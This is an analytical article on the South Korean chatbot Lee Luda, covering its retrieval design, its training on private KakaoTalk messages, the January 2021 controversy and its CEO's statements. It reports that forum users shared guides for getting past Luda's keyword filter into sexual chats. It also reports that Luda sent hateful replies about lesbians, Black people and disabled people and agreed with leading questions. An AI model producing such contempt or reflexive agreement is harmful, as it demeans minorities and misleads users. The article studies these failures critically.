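# Kim Jong-yoon's January 2021 statements on the chatbot Lee Luda

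## What Lee Luda was, how it chose its replies and what went wrong

Lee Luda was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female university student. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, opened it to the public on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and took it down within three weeks. By then users had sexually harassed it, it had sent hateful remarks about several minorities, and people had learned that it drew on private messages. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, defended the chatbot in a blog post on 8 January 2021 and issued a statement about its suspension on 11 January. Many of Kim's claims depend on where Luda's sentences came from and whether its users could change them.

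Scatter Lab was founded in 2011, and before Luda its business was analysing text messages for signs of people's feelings. Its best-known product was Science of Love, an app launched in 2016. A customer exported a chat from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app, and paid about $4.50 for an analysis. According to Oh, in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, the app looked at cues such as the average reply time, who tended to text first, and the phrases and emoticons used, then reported whether the other person had romantic feelings for the customer. The other person had no say in this, which became one of the privacy complaints in January 2021. Investors including the games company NCSOFT and Softbank Ventures had put more than 6.4 billion won (about $5 million) into the firm.

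Luda's designers drew it as a slim young woman in crop tops and baggy jeans, gave it an Instagram page and promoted it as everyone's first AI friend. Moon (2021), in *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, adds that the character liked fried chicken. Kim and a colleague later gave different reasons for making the character female. Oh found in the company's later ethics guideline that Scatter Lab had also filtered out chat material that did not suit a female student, such as talk of compulsory military service or professional work.

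A test version with 1,500 users began running on 15 June 2020 (Choi and Hong, *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Case and Its Implications*, 2021). According to Choi, in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*, the public version had 320,000 users by early January 2021, about 210,000 of them active on a given day, and they had held 70 million chats. Choi also reports that 85% of the users were in their teens and 12% in their twenties. The number of users had passed 750,000 by the time the chatbot was suspended (Yonhap, *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection*, 2021).

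### How Luda produced a reply

Luda was a retrieval chatbot, which means it picked its replies from a store of existing sentences rather than composing them as it went, as a generative chatbot such as ChatGPT does.

The most reliable figures for the data come from the Personal Information Protection Commission (the Privacy Commission), the regulator that investigated Scatter Lab and ruled against it on 28 April 2021. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* summarises the findings. The Privacy Commission found that Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk sentences from about 600,000 users of Science of Love and a sister app, Text At, or nearly 16,000 sentences per user. Scatter Lab also built a response database of about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties, and Luda's replies came from this database.

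Most press reports said Lee Luda was trained on 10 billion messages or conversations, the round number Scatter Lab had advertised. Lee, in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, gives the figure as 100 billion. This is probably a translation error, because Korean counts large numbers in units of a hundred million and writes 10 billion as 100 of those units.

*이루다 Overview*, Yoon's technical survey from Hanyang University, describes how Lee Luda worked. Scatter Lab started from BERT, a kind of language model introduced by Google in 2018 that reads text but doesn't write it. The engineers trained their own version only on chats, because in their tests this gave the best model for small talk. The model was trained to guess hidden words and to judge whether sentences were in the right order. With enough training, it could estimate how well one chat message follows another.

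The engineers then cleaned the response database. They took out duplicates, poor sentences and sentences that clashed with the persona.

When a user wrote to Luda, the program took the recent conversation, up to ten turns in the 2020 version, and converted it into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It did the same for the stored sentences and fetched those whose numbers were closest to the conversation's. It then scored how well each one continued the conversation and sent the one with the highest score. In Yoon's example, which describes an earlier version of the model, a user asks what to eat for dinner. The model sends a stored suggestion of black-bean noodles, which scores 0.9, rather than an excited "me too", which scores 0.6, or a doubtful "well…", which scores 0.01.

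So a real woman had once typed each of Luda's replies, to somebody else and about something else, and the program kept the sentence without its original context. Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports that, according to Scatter Lab, the database held individual, independent sentences. The score measured how well a reply fit the conversation, so a cruel sentence could beat a kind one that fit less well. Database cleaning and a keyword filter, which blocks messages or replies containing listed words, were meant to stop such replies.

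Yoon counts control as an advantage of retrieval. If engineers delete a sentence from the store, the chatbot can't send it, whereas a generative model may still produce something new. But every reply then depends on the store, which held 100 million sentences. A person reading one sentence a second, without sleep, would need more than three years to get through them. Luda 2.0, which Scatter Lab released in late 2022, generates its replies instead.

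Luda did not learn from its users while it was in service. Oh considers this the main technical difference between Luda and Tay, the Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within 16 hours in 2016 after it had posted racist and other offensive messages. Tay learned from what Twitter users wrote to it, while Luda chose its replies from a database of 100 million sentences that predated its launch. However, one news report, *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics*, states that users' interactions fed the system, and users themselves talked of "training" Luda. This impression is understandable because the program read the last several turns before it chose a reply, so a user who kept pushing a conversation in one direction got replies that went the same way. Luda also kept an intimacy level for each user, which rose as the conversation grew warmer. But a user's messages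 and intimacy level did not change the database or affect other users' chats.

### Sexual harassment by users

The first trouble came from users. On 30 December, a week after the launch, a post that treated Luda as a sexual object appeared on the online forum Arca.live. Others followed there and on DC Inside, a large forum site similar to Reddit. Some explained how to draw the chatbot into sexual conversations, with screenshots as proof, and users wrote about turning it into a "sex slave".

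Luda had a keyword filter from the start. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reports that Scatter Lab had set the chatbot to refuse certain words and expressions, so the guides are evidence that determined users could get past the filter.

Members of Arca.live argued over whether anyone can harass a chatbot, some holding that an algorithm with no life of its own cannot be injured. Oh answers by pointing to Scatter Lab's decision to present the program as a young woman and build it from messages that young women had written, largely to romantic partners. Oh suggests that these messages may explain why Luda went along with sexual advances so readily. This is plausible given how the retrieval worked, but it remains a guess because Scatter Lab has not let the public see how much sexual talk the original chats contained.

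### Hostile remarks by Luda

Luda's users often supplied only a topic, and the contempt in the replies came from the database. *"Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy*, by Buaeri, lists several replies then in circulation, in which Luda called lesbians "disgusting", said that Black people "look creepy", and expressed disgust at the subway seats South Korea reserves for pregnant women.

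Luda's reply about disability is reported in two versions. In Buaeri's, a user asks what happens if someone is disabled, and Luda answers that they have "no choice but to die". In Moon's, the user asks what Luda would do if it were disabled, and it answers, "I'd rather die." These look like two translations of one exchange, since Korean sentences often leave out the subject. The first reads as a verdict on disabled people, the second as horror at the thought of being like them. Neither is harmless, but the difference between them shows the risk of relying too heavily on the English wording of any single screenshot.

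For such a reply to reach a user, a sentence had to be in the store, remain there after the cleaning, pass the keyword filter and score higher than the other candidates. The sentence did not have to be hateful when its author wrote it. "It's disgusting" may have been about a lesbian couple or a plate of food, and no outsider can tell which. It contains no slur, so a filter that looks for listed words is unlikely to catch it, but it becomes hate speech when it is the reply to a question about lesbians.

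Some users also asked the chatbot leading questions. In one exchange that Moon reports, a user asked whether Luda meant that women's rights were unimportant, and Luda said that it personally thought so. A program that ranks sentences by fit will tend to agree, because agreement is a natural reply to almost any question phrased that way. However, the best study of the screenshots found that leading questions do not account for everything.

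### Two studies of dialogues that users shared

That study is *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected posts from the Luda board on DC Inside from 1 to 8 January 2021, a period chosen to end before a wave of trolls arrived. They kept only posts with a usable screenshot of a chat, which left 639 dialogues. Three researchers sorted each dialogue by type of conversation and by purpose, meaning whether the user seemed to be testing the chatbot. Their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa was 0.648 for type and 0.604 for purpose, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

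Friendly and romantic conversations made up 41.79% of the sample. Hostile ones made up 23.48%, with 13.93% involving sexual perversion or harassment and 9.55% involving hate speech or contentious social issues. The researchers saw no attempt to test Luda in 49.14% of the dialogues. When users did test it, they most often checked how good the technology was, for instance whether it remembered earlier messages or coped with typing errors.

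Cho and colleagues sorted the dialogues mainly by what the user had typed, and consulted Luda's side only where it helped to clarify the user's intention, so the 9.55% is not the rate at which Luda produced hate. They note briefly, without giving a count, that in some dialogues Luda brought up controversial content first with a user who was not trying to test it, and the astonished user then reported it on the board. Provocation by users therefore cannot explain every hateful reply.

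The team's 2022 paper, *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, compares the user's tone in the same 639 dialogues with the title the user gave each post. In 49 cases the user was warm in both. In 104 the user was warm to Luda but mocked it, or was otherwise negative, in front of the other members, so a friendly screenshot was not reliable evidence of a friendly user. The researchers agreed least about this double-faced group (a kappa of 0.452), so the exact number is somewhat uncertain.

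None of this can show how common hateful replies were. People post chats that are funny, touching or shocking, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that users' choice of screenshots may have skewed the sample. The sample also comes from only eight days of posts on one fan board, while Luda had held 70 million chats by early January. Newspapers were even more selective about the screenshots they published. Estimating a rate would require a random sample of conversations from Scatter Lab's logs.

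### From launch to suspension

The press took little notice of Luda until the second week of January. Choi and Hong searched the news pages of Naver, South Korea's main portal, and after weeding out duplicates and very short items found six articles up to 7 January and 340 in the five days that followed. Of those 340, they assigned 61 to the sexual harassment, 81 to discrimination and hate, 112 to the two privacy disputes (consent and leaked data) and 86 to the suspension. The main dates are these:

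- **23 December 2020:** Scatter Lab launches Luda on Facebook Messenger.
- **30 December:** A post that treats Luda as a sexual object appears on Arca.live.
- **8 January 2021:** Kim answers questions about the harassment on the development team's blog.
- **9–10 January:** Screenshots of the hostile remarks draw public criticism, and users of Science of Love protest over the use of their chats.
- **11 January:** Scatter Lab apologises and announces that it will suspend the service. Yonhap has Luda going offline the same day.
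- **12 January:** The suspension takes effect, by Choi and Hong's dating, and the Privacy Commission opens its investigation.

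## The 8 January blog post: harassment foreseen, faults to be trained away

On Friday 8 January 2021, 16 days after the launch, Kim answered questions from the public on the development team's official blog. Guides to sexual chats with Luda had been circulating for more than a week, and the service was still running. Kim wrote that Scatter Lab had expected users to abuse the chatbot, that a keyword filter could not stop every bad conversation, that hostile messages would help train a better Luda, and that the chatbot's gender made little difference. The post was in Korean, and the quotations below come from English press reports, whose selections and translations differ.

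### What Kim had foreseen

According to The Korea Herald, Kim acknowledged that he "had expected this controversy to ignite", by which he probably meant that he had expected users to mistreat Luda. Choi, in *"Looks Like Lesbian Genitalia"… 'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*, quotes him at greater length as saying that experience with earlier services had made it "obvious and fully expected" that humans would treat an AI in socially unacceptable ways. Choi presents this as the company's answer to the row over sexual harassment, and Luda's hostile remarks drew wide criticism only over the following two days. The Korea Herald article opens with both the sexual messages and Luda's own offensive comments, so a reader could conclude that Kim had launched the chatbot knowing it would insult lesbians. Kim does not claim in any of the quoted passages to have predicted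 what Luda would write about minorities.

This defence has some force, because abuse by users is not by itself evidence of a careless launch. People insult and proposition chatbots of every kind, and a company that waited for them to stop would never release one.

But Scatter Lab could also have planned for the abuse it expected. It was free to choose the chatbot's character, the minimum age of its users, how many people it let in at once and how Luda would respond when a conversation turned sexual. It opened the service to hundreds of thousands of people, most of them teenagers, and relied on a filter that Kim himself described as leaky. The precautions he mentioned were an initial response and the continual addition of keywords that the filter had missed. Oh writes that Scatter Lab did not change the conversation algorithm until users began to point out the hate speech. Both accounts can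 be true, because adding keywords to a filter does not change the program that ranks the replies.

Lee Jae-woong, who founded the web portal Daum and later ran the car-sharing company Socar, argued that the main problem was the company, not the users who abused its product. In Choi's translation, he said Scatter Lab should have filtered out discrimination and hatred from the start "even if they did not anticipate misuse". The translation in *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* omits that clause and mentions only the company's promise to fix the problem. If Choi's version is right, he was allowing that Scatter Lab might not have foreseen the misuse, although Kim had said the day before that it had, and his argument would be stronger without that concession.

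Lee quotes Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, as arguing that because deep learning produces results that are hard to foresee or explain, the developers should have run enough simulations and beta tests before opening Luda to the public. Scatter Lab had tested Luda for about six months, so the disagreement is about how much testing was needed and what kind.

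Microsoft had responded differently over Tay. In an apology quoted in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (Bryson, 2016), the company said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had "made a critical oversight for this specific attack", and it took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Bryson argues that bots should never bear moral responsibility for what they do, and that keeping that responsibility with people takes policy and some leadership from powerful companies. She praised Microsoft for that reason.

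Microsoft and Scatter Lab both expected abuse in general, but Microsoft missed a particular method of attack and Scatter Lab missed what its own database could produce. Microsoft apologised for its lack of foresight after taking Tay down. Kim said that he had foreseen the trouble. He admitted that the filter did not catch everything, but he treated this as a limit of the technique, and Luda stayed online.

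### What a keyword filter misses

Kim was right that keywords cannot block every inappropriate conversation, partly because users can replace a blocked word with a euphemism. Choi reports that Luda's filter held a list of sexual words and that users had already got past it this way. Staff can add a euphemism to the list once they notice it, but users can then think of another.

Luda's own replies are a harder problem, as an invented example shows. A student asks a friend whether she wants coriander on her noodles, and the friend types "I really dislike that". The sentence goes into the response database. Months later, a user asks Luda what it thinks of gay men. "I really dislike that" works as an answer, so the program may rank it highly and send it. The filter checks for listed words, so it would not block this reply, which contains none.

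The engineers could ban the word "dislike", but then Luda could no longer use it about coriander or rain. They could make Luda refuse any message that names a minority. This would stop the exchange above, but it would also stop a gay user from talking to Luda about being gay. Users could easily get round it by mentioning in one message that the two men next door are a couple, then asking in the next, "What do you think of that?"

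Kim gave a similar example seven months later, in an interview with him and Scatter Lab's product chief, Choi Ye-ji (Chea, 2021, *Lee Lu-da 2.0*). He pointed out that "I don't like that person" is not a discriminatory sentence but can become one in some contexts. Jang, Kim and Park argue more generally, in *A New Dataset for Ethical Dialogue Generation in Multi-Turn Conversations*, that a conversation is more than a set of separate utterances, so a system that checks each utterance alone will miss cases that depend on context.

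Jang and colleagues also accept that classifiers suppress much unethical speech. These models learn from labelled examples to judge whether a sentence is offensive, so they don't depend on a fixed list of words. Scatter Lab therefore had more options than a keyword list, though perhaps not good ones in 2020. Park, Na and Park, in *A New Dataset for Korean Toxic Comment Detection*, found only one existing Korean dataset for this task when they built theirs in 2021. Jeon, in *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics*, thought the developer needed a separate AI to censor the language data, but that technical limits ruled this out for the time being.

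This seems too pessimistic. Engineers can train a rough classifier on one dataset. A cruder safeguard, which needs no dataset, is to have the chatbot send a fixed, neutral reply when a message names a sensitive topic. Microsoft had done this with Tay for a few subjects, including the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. Fixed replies make conversation dull, and they would have missed the question about the neighbours, but they would probably have caught the blunt questions about lesbians and disabled people whose answers newspapers reported.

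Kim's account of the pilot helps explain why the filter was so limited. He told Chea that roughly 2,000 people had tried Luda for about six months before the launch (Choi and Hong put the number at 1,500). Staff picked out biased and violent words from these conversations and banned Luda from using them. Kim called this insufficient because the banned words came from conversations with only 2,000 people, while 820,000 then talked to Luda.

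For unusual tricks, the arithmetic supports Kim. Suppose one user in 5,000 would think of a certain euphemism. There is about a 67% chance that none of 2,000 testers would think of it, but roughly 164 of the 820,000 later users would. Any one of them could post it on a forum, after which it would no longer be rare. Judging by Kim's account, the testers had no forums full of such guides.

However, it is easy to ask a chatbot what it thinks of lesbians or Black people. A few employees with a list of groups that people commonly despise could have put such questions to Luda in an afternoon. The method Kim described depended on what testers happened to talk about, and he mentioned nobody whose job was to provoke the chatbot. A larger pilot of the same kind would have produced a longer list of banned words, but that list would still not have blocked "I really dislike that".

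Lee Jae-woong wrote that if the training data is biased, the company should supplement or correct it, and that it is unacceptable to shift responsibility onto the software's logic or the data. Kim's point about keywords does not answer this complaint either, because Scatter Lab had chosen both the logic and the data.

### Training on hostile messages, and the comparison with Tay

Kim said Scatter Lab would train Luda further, using the hostile attacks as material, and expected to apply the first results within the first quarter of 2021. Bu, in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)*, quotes him as promising that Luda would not blindly repeat bad words but would come to understand more accurately that they were bad. In The Korea Herald's version, Luda, like a human, would take a while to socialise properly.

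In practice this meant using labellers, people who read examples and mark which are acceptable to say. The press reports do not explain how their judgments would have reached the chatbot, but there is an obvious way to do this in a program that ranks stored replies. Labellers could mark "I really dislike that" as unacceptable after a question about gay men and acceptable after a question about coriander. Engineers could then train the scoring model to score the reply lower only in the first case. This is better than a longer list of keywords because the model would score the reply together with the question.

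The training is also slow, because people have to label a great many pairs before a model can generalise from them, and the first quarter still had 82 days to run. In the passages that the press quoted from the post, Kim did not propose taking Luda offline in the meantime. Its mostly teenage users would therefore have kept encountering the faults for up to 12 weeks while supplying the abuse that Scatter Lab needed to fix them.

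Kim used the same plan to answer the comparison with Tay. He wrote that he did not know exactly how Microsoft had trained Tay, but that it seemed to have learned without intermediate steps. Luda, he said, would not learn from its conversations with users immediately, and labellers would be involved in between.

The distinction was correct for Luda, since users' messages did not alter the database while the service ran. It was roughly correct for Tay. Users prompted many of Tay's worst tweets by telling it to "repeat after me", which may have involved no learning. Others, such as its reply that the Holocaust "was made up", were not prompted this way.

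Much of the press still treated the two cases as the same. The Korea Herald article that carried Kim's denial described Luda in its subheadline as "taught hate speech". Two weeks later, DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021) described the chatbot as "effectively hijacked by users".

Kim was right to reject this account, but doing so did not help Scatter Lab. If users could not change the database, they had not taught Luda its prejudices. Scatter Lab had already put the sentences there by 23 December. Microsoft could blame a coordinated attack for what Tay had become. Kim had also foreseen attacks, but by his own description of how Luda learned, they could not have been the source of its hostile sentences.

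According to Oh's summary, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), an article about Tay, argues that developers who let "learning software" interact directly with the public carry an extra burden of care, and should limit its contact with the public until they have tested it thoroughly. The term covers any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Luda, as it ran in January 2021, fell outside this definition, which made it easier to test. Tay could behave well in the laboratory and then learn something new on Twitter, but Luda's whole stock of replies existed before launch. Scatter Lab could have run thousands of questions through the program and read much the same answers that the public would later get.

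Oh also traces the hostile remarks to the data, partly because they appeared within days, which seems too soon for Luda to have learned them from users. The speed is weak evidence, since Tay learned from users and went wrong within hours. The way Luda selected its replies is better evidence. Oh hesitates over this explanation, finding it hard to believe that chats between heterosexual couples are full of hatred towards gay people, but the explanation requires very few hateful sentences. If one in a million stored sentences expressed such hatred, a database of 100 million would contain 100 of them, and Luda needed only one to answer a question. Harmless sentences like the one about coriander would add to the number of possible hostile replies.

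### The dispute over the female persona

When asked why Luda was a 20-year-old female student, Kim replied that Scatter Lab was considering both male and female chatbots and that the female version "simply came out first" because of the development schedule. He also wrote that neither the user's gender nor the AI's made a big difference in how people swore at or sexually harassed an AI.

Choi Ye-ji gave other reasons in a broadcast interview that Oh translates. The team had considered both genders, but most of its members were women and thought they would be better at creating a female character. She added that the main target audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. In *인간의 가장 친한 친구, '이루다'* ("Humans' best friend, 'Luda'"), a column in the magazine *Art in Culture*, Gu (2021) reports a similar answer from a radio interview. The developers said in that interview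 that they had hoped Luda would be a best friend who eased women's loneliness.

These explanations can all be true. The schedule would explain why there was no male version yet, and the make-up of the team would explain why it began with a female one. But Choi Ye-ji's answer assumes that a chatbot's gender affects how much people like it. If gender matters to users looking for a friend, it presumably also matters to users looking for someone to degrade.

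In the press reports, Kim gives no evidence for his claim. A fair test would offer similar users a male and a female chatbot of equal ability and compare the abuse each received, but Scatter Lab had no male Luda. Oh leaves open whether a male Luda would have been treated differently. Much of the abuse clearly took a form aimed at women. Choi reports that users called Luda a Korean slur for a promiscuous woman. A male chatbot might still have attracted just as much abuse of another kind.

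Lee Jae-woong thought the outcome was predictable. In the Facebook post that Lee quotes, he wrote that a woman of that age easily becomes a target of sexual harassment in Korean society, and that developers who considered this would have chosen a different age and gender. Oh's account of the background supports him. South Korea had recently had the "Nth Room" case, in which men ran a sexual exploitation ring on the messaging app Telegram, and the case of Sora.net, a website at the centre of one of the country's largest revenge pornography scandals.

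This criticism is stronger because Kim wrote in his post that abuse was fully expected. He could reply that another persona would have fared no better, but only if gender made no difference. His defence of the launch therefore depends on a claim that nobody had tested.

By August 2021 Kim was answering the harsher charge that the persona itself was discriminatory. He told Chea that many people imagined misogynist male developers in their thirties had invented an obedient, cute 20-year-old. He said Luda's developers, including Choi Ye-ji, were women in their twenties and thirties who cared about women's rights, and he could not agree that they had created Luda for sexual harassment.

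In 2025, Oh objected that the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the company's software developers and engineers were men. Kim and Oh could both be right if a mostly female team shaped the character inside a mostly male company, but neither gives a headcount. Knowing the team's makeup would not settle much, because a team of women could also make the mistake Gu describes. Kim was defending the developers' motives, while Gu argues that, whatever they had hoped for, they made it easier for people to harass by giving lovers' private chats to a chatbot in the form of a young woman.

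Oh's criticism also applies to the data, since Scatter Lab had selected the sentences to fit the character. A male version would presumably have needed a different database as well as a new name and picture. That is consistent with Kim's remark about the schedule, but it also means that gender shaped the whole product, including its data.

Oh compares Luda with voice assistants such as Siri and Cortana, which typically had young, friendly female voices by default. A United Nations report on such assistants is titled *I'd Blush If I Could*, after Siri's former reply to a sexist insult. The worry is that such products present women as tolerant of harassment, or even pleased by it. Oh finds Choi Ye-ji's appeal to the target audience too simple because it treats the choice as consumer preference and ignores the habit of regarding intimacy as women's work.

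Oh's argument goes too far if it means that no company should offer women a female character as a friend. It is stronger against what Scatter Lab did, which was to release a young female character, whose replies came largely from romantic chats, to a public that the company expected to harass her, with a keyword filter as the main protection. Scatter Lab could have kept the character and made Luda end the conversation when a user became abusive.

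## The backlash, the apology and the suspension

Kim's post of Friday 8 January dealt mainly with what users were doing to Luda. Over the weekend the public also began to object to Luda's own remarks and the private messages they drew on, and it was harder to blame users for either. By Monday afternoon Scatter Lab had apologised and announced that it would suspend the service.

### How the dispute changed over the weekend

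On Saturday Lee Jae-woong, the former head of Socar, posted a screenshot on Facebook in which Luda said it hated homosexuality and found it low-class. According to Choi, the user had asked why Luda disliked lesbians. The question assumed that Luda disliked them, though it may have followed an earlier hostile reply. After the post, people argued less about the forum guides and more about what Luda wrote.

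By Sunday, customers of Science of Love were protesting that Scatter Lab had built Luda from their chats. According to Choi, they complained that real names, bank account numbers and the names of account holders had surfaced. Bu reported that others said Luda had mentioned detailed addresses, or had imitated an ex-lover's tone when they typed the ex-lover's pet name. A name with a street address would be stronger evidence of a leak than the pet-name story, which is weak because a program that matches its reply to the conversation will tend to answer one endearment with another.

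That day Scatter Lab apologised to these customers for not telling them specifically that it would use their data for new services. It said it had de-identified all the training data, offered to delete the data of anyone who objected, and promised to add a notice and a confirmation step to the app. Social media users had begun a hashtag campaign calling for Luda to be stopped immediately, but the service kept running.

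The privacy complaint also involved people who had never written to Luda. A woman whose boyfriend had uploaded their messages in 2018 had not provoked the chatbot or even heard of it, so Scatter Lab could not answer her by pointing to users' misuse of the chatbot.

### Who was responsible

Lee Jae-woong, who blamed the company more than its users, called on Saturday for Scatter Lab to suspend Luda and resume the service after a "social audit" on discrimination and hatred. By Sunday, Buaeri reports, he was asking more specifically that Luda first pass at least a minimum test for discrimination and hatred in line with social norms. He accepted that AI would always be imperfect, but argued that because people choose the design and the data, people must also check the results.

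Scatter Lab could have run such a test, but agreeing on what counted as a fail would have been harder. Lee appealed to social consensus, but South Korea had no comprehensive anti-discrimination law. He thought a bill by Jang Hye-young, a Justice Party lawmaker, should bar chatbots from expressing discrimination. Few people would have objected to a test for contempt towards disabled people, but one covering homosexuality, the subject of Lee's own screenshot, would have drawn Scatter Lab into an ongoing political dispute. The company could still have set its own standard without waiting for parliament.

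On Monday, the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association made a similar demand, asking Scatter Lab to suspend Luda and release it again only after applying AI ethics guidelines, as quoted in Lim's *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy*. The association blamed the biased answers on poorly selected and cleaned data. It also told consumers to behave properly, saying that sexually harassing a chatbot may not be a legal problem but is certainly an ethical one. Its chairman, Jeon Chang-bae, told Lee Hyo-jin of The Korea Times that the firm was fundamentally responsible for launching an ill-prepared service and that schools should teach children about the misuse of technology.

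Namgung Hoon, chief executive of Kakao Games, which belongs to the same group as KakaoTalk, defended Scatter Lab. In a Facebook post that Bu quotes in *Kakao Games' Namgung Hoon on AI 'Iruda' Controversy*, he argued that Luda had merely exposed hatred that already existed among the generation whose chats it was trained on, and that society should therefore reflect on itself. He would not accept such answers from a character that played a teacher or counsellor, but he saw Luda as just one of many AI characters to come. He applauded the company and worried that ill-fitting regulation would stifle a new industry.

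Contempt from a friend can hurt as much as contempt from a teacher, even if it is reasonable to expect more of a teacher than of a casual companion. Scatter Lab promoted Luda as a first AI friend, and most of its users were teenagers, some of them presumably gay. Namgung's comparison of Luda to a mirror is also doubtful. A harmless sentence could become an insult in the wrong context, so Luda's replies are poor evidence of what young Koreans think. And if Luda did reflect their views accurately, Scatter Lab still chose to present those views to the public.

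The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) reports that others in the industry shared his fear of regulation and also worried about losing investment. Four civic groups, including Lawyers for a Democratic Society, wanted more regulation. Choi reports in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation* that the groups argued in a statement on 13 January that ethical conduct should not depend on companies' goodwill. They gave the example of Science of Love, whose login screen treated logging in as agreement to the privacy policy, although they said the law required separate consent for each item.

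Some of the app's customers went to lawyers, and by 11 January they had opened a chat room to prepare a class action. On 21 January there were 286 applicants, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, and the next day there were around 400, according to *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (Shin, 2021). They asked a court to make Scatter Lab preserve the full collection of KakaoTalk messages and the response database because they feared losing their evidence. Another angry customer, however, had petitioned the presidential office on 12 January for the destruction of all the personal data that Scatter Lab held.

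Writing four years later, Oh considers whether to blame an online culture already hostile to women, the users, or the developers. She finds it difficult to blame the developers alone, because the public does not know how much abuse or prejudice the original chats contained. This is too generous to Scatter Lab, which could read the chats. The missing information would only show which of two mistakes the developers made. Either the chats were full of hatred and the company cleaned them badly, or they contained very little and its program made hateful replies out of ordinary sentences.

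Users were responsible for harassing Luda and for writing guides that helped others do it. The Diplomat and Asia Times also said users had trained Luda to express hatred, an excuse that Kim himself had ruled out on 8 January. Scatter Lab alone had decided to use the private messages.

### The statement of 11 January

According to Hwang's *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"*, reporters waited at Scatter Lab's office on Monday afternoon while outside lawyers reviewed the text. Bu's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* gives the fullest English account of what the company then released.

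Scatter Lab apologised for Luda's discriminatory remarks about minorities and said the remarks did not reflect its "core values", as translated in Pulse's *Korea's controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021). This was a real change from Friday's post. The staff probably did not share Luda's apparent opinions, but disowning those opinions does not answer Lee Jae-woong's complaint about the data.

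The press quoted no apology for the sexual harassment or for the choice of persona. Oh accuses the company of staying silent about the harassment. That criticism fits Monday's statement better than Friday's post, in which Kim had discussed the harassment at some length.

Scatter Lab then defended its preparations, saying that during the beta test its staff had immediately applied a separate filter whenever they found discriminatory terms or hateful expressions aimed at particular groups. It said they had dealt with the cases known so far and were adding new expressions and keywords as they found them.

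This defence may have conceded more than the company intended. On Friday Kim had claimed to foresee only that users would behave badly. The company's wording leaves unclear whether testers or Luda had written the expressions found in the beta test. If Luda had written some of them, Scatter Lab had known for months before the launch that its database could produce contempt for minorities. Kim had also admitted the limits of the company's remedy three days earlier.

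Scatter Lab said that it had used the private messages from Science of Love within the scope of a privacy policy that customers had agreed to. It apologised for not explaining this clearly enough. The policy did say that Scatter Lab would use the information to develop new services, but few people who paid for an analysis of a boyfriend's texts would have taken that to include a chatbot. Kim Borami, a lawyer quoted by Yonhap, objected that the company had general consent for marketing and advertising but none for using a third person's information.

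Scatter Lab also said on 11 January that it had already removed nicknames, names and email addresses, and had deleted all numbers and English text, so no identifying information had leaked. Deleting digits removes phone, account and flat numbers, and deleting Latin letters removes most email addresses, but names written in Korean are much harder to remove. Haneul, for example, is both a given name and the ordinary word for "sky". A filter that deleted it everywhere would also remove it from sentences about the sky, while a more cautious filter would leave some people's names in place. On 13 January Yonhap reported the company's admission that its filter had failed to remove every name, "depending on the context", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier assurance.

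At the end of the statement, Scatter Lab said it expected AI to converse at a human level within five years, and hoped it would become a warm conversation partner who comforts marginalised people and social minorities. Some lonely users did find comfort in Luda. Kim told Chea in August that one had written to say Luda had congratulated them on a birthday their parents ignored. But the people Scatter Lab hoped to comfort included those Luda had insulted, who had the most to lose from befriending a chatbot that was sometimes hostile to them.

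The company promised to bring back an improved Luda. On Friday Kim had planned to improve the chatbot while people kept using it. Now he accepted that it should be offline during the work, which is most of what Lee Jae-woong had asked for, although the press reports mention no test that Luda would have to pass before coming back.

### When and why Scatter Lab suspended Luda

Scatter Lab announced the suspension on Monday 11 January. Bu and Pulse both date the statement to that day, so Lee Hyo-jin's date of 12 January is probably a mistake. The reports disagree about when the service stopped. Yonhap reported that Luda went offline on Monday, while Wooyoung Lee wrote in *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe* (2021) that the company closed it on Tuesday. Chea gives Monday in *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages* (2021) and Tuesday in her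 August interview with Kim. Perhaps some users could still reach Luda on Tuesday. The common phrase "20 days" fits both dates, because 11 January was the 20th day of the service and 12 January was 20 days after the launch.

Sources also disagree about why Luda was suspended. *The Impact of Ethical Issues on Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Kim, 2021) calls hate speech against LGBT people the primary reason. The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021) also describes the suspension as a response to complaints about offensive language. Oh thinks privacy was decisive. She points out that Scatter Lab suspended Luda only after the controversy had spread to the private messages, and she counts the Privacy Commission's intervention among the direct causes of the shutdown.

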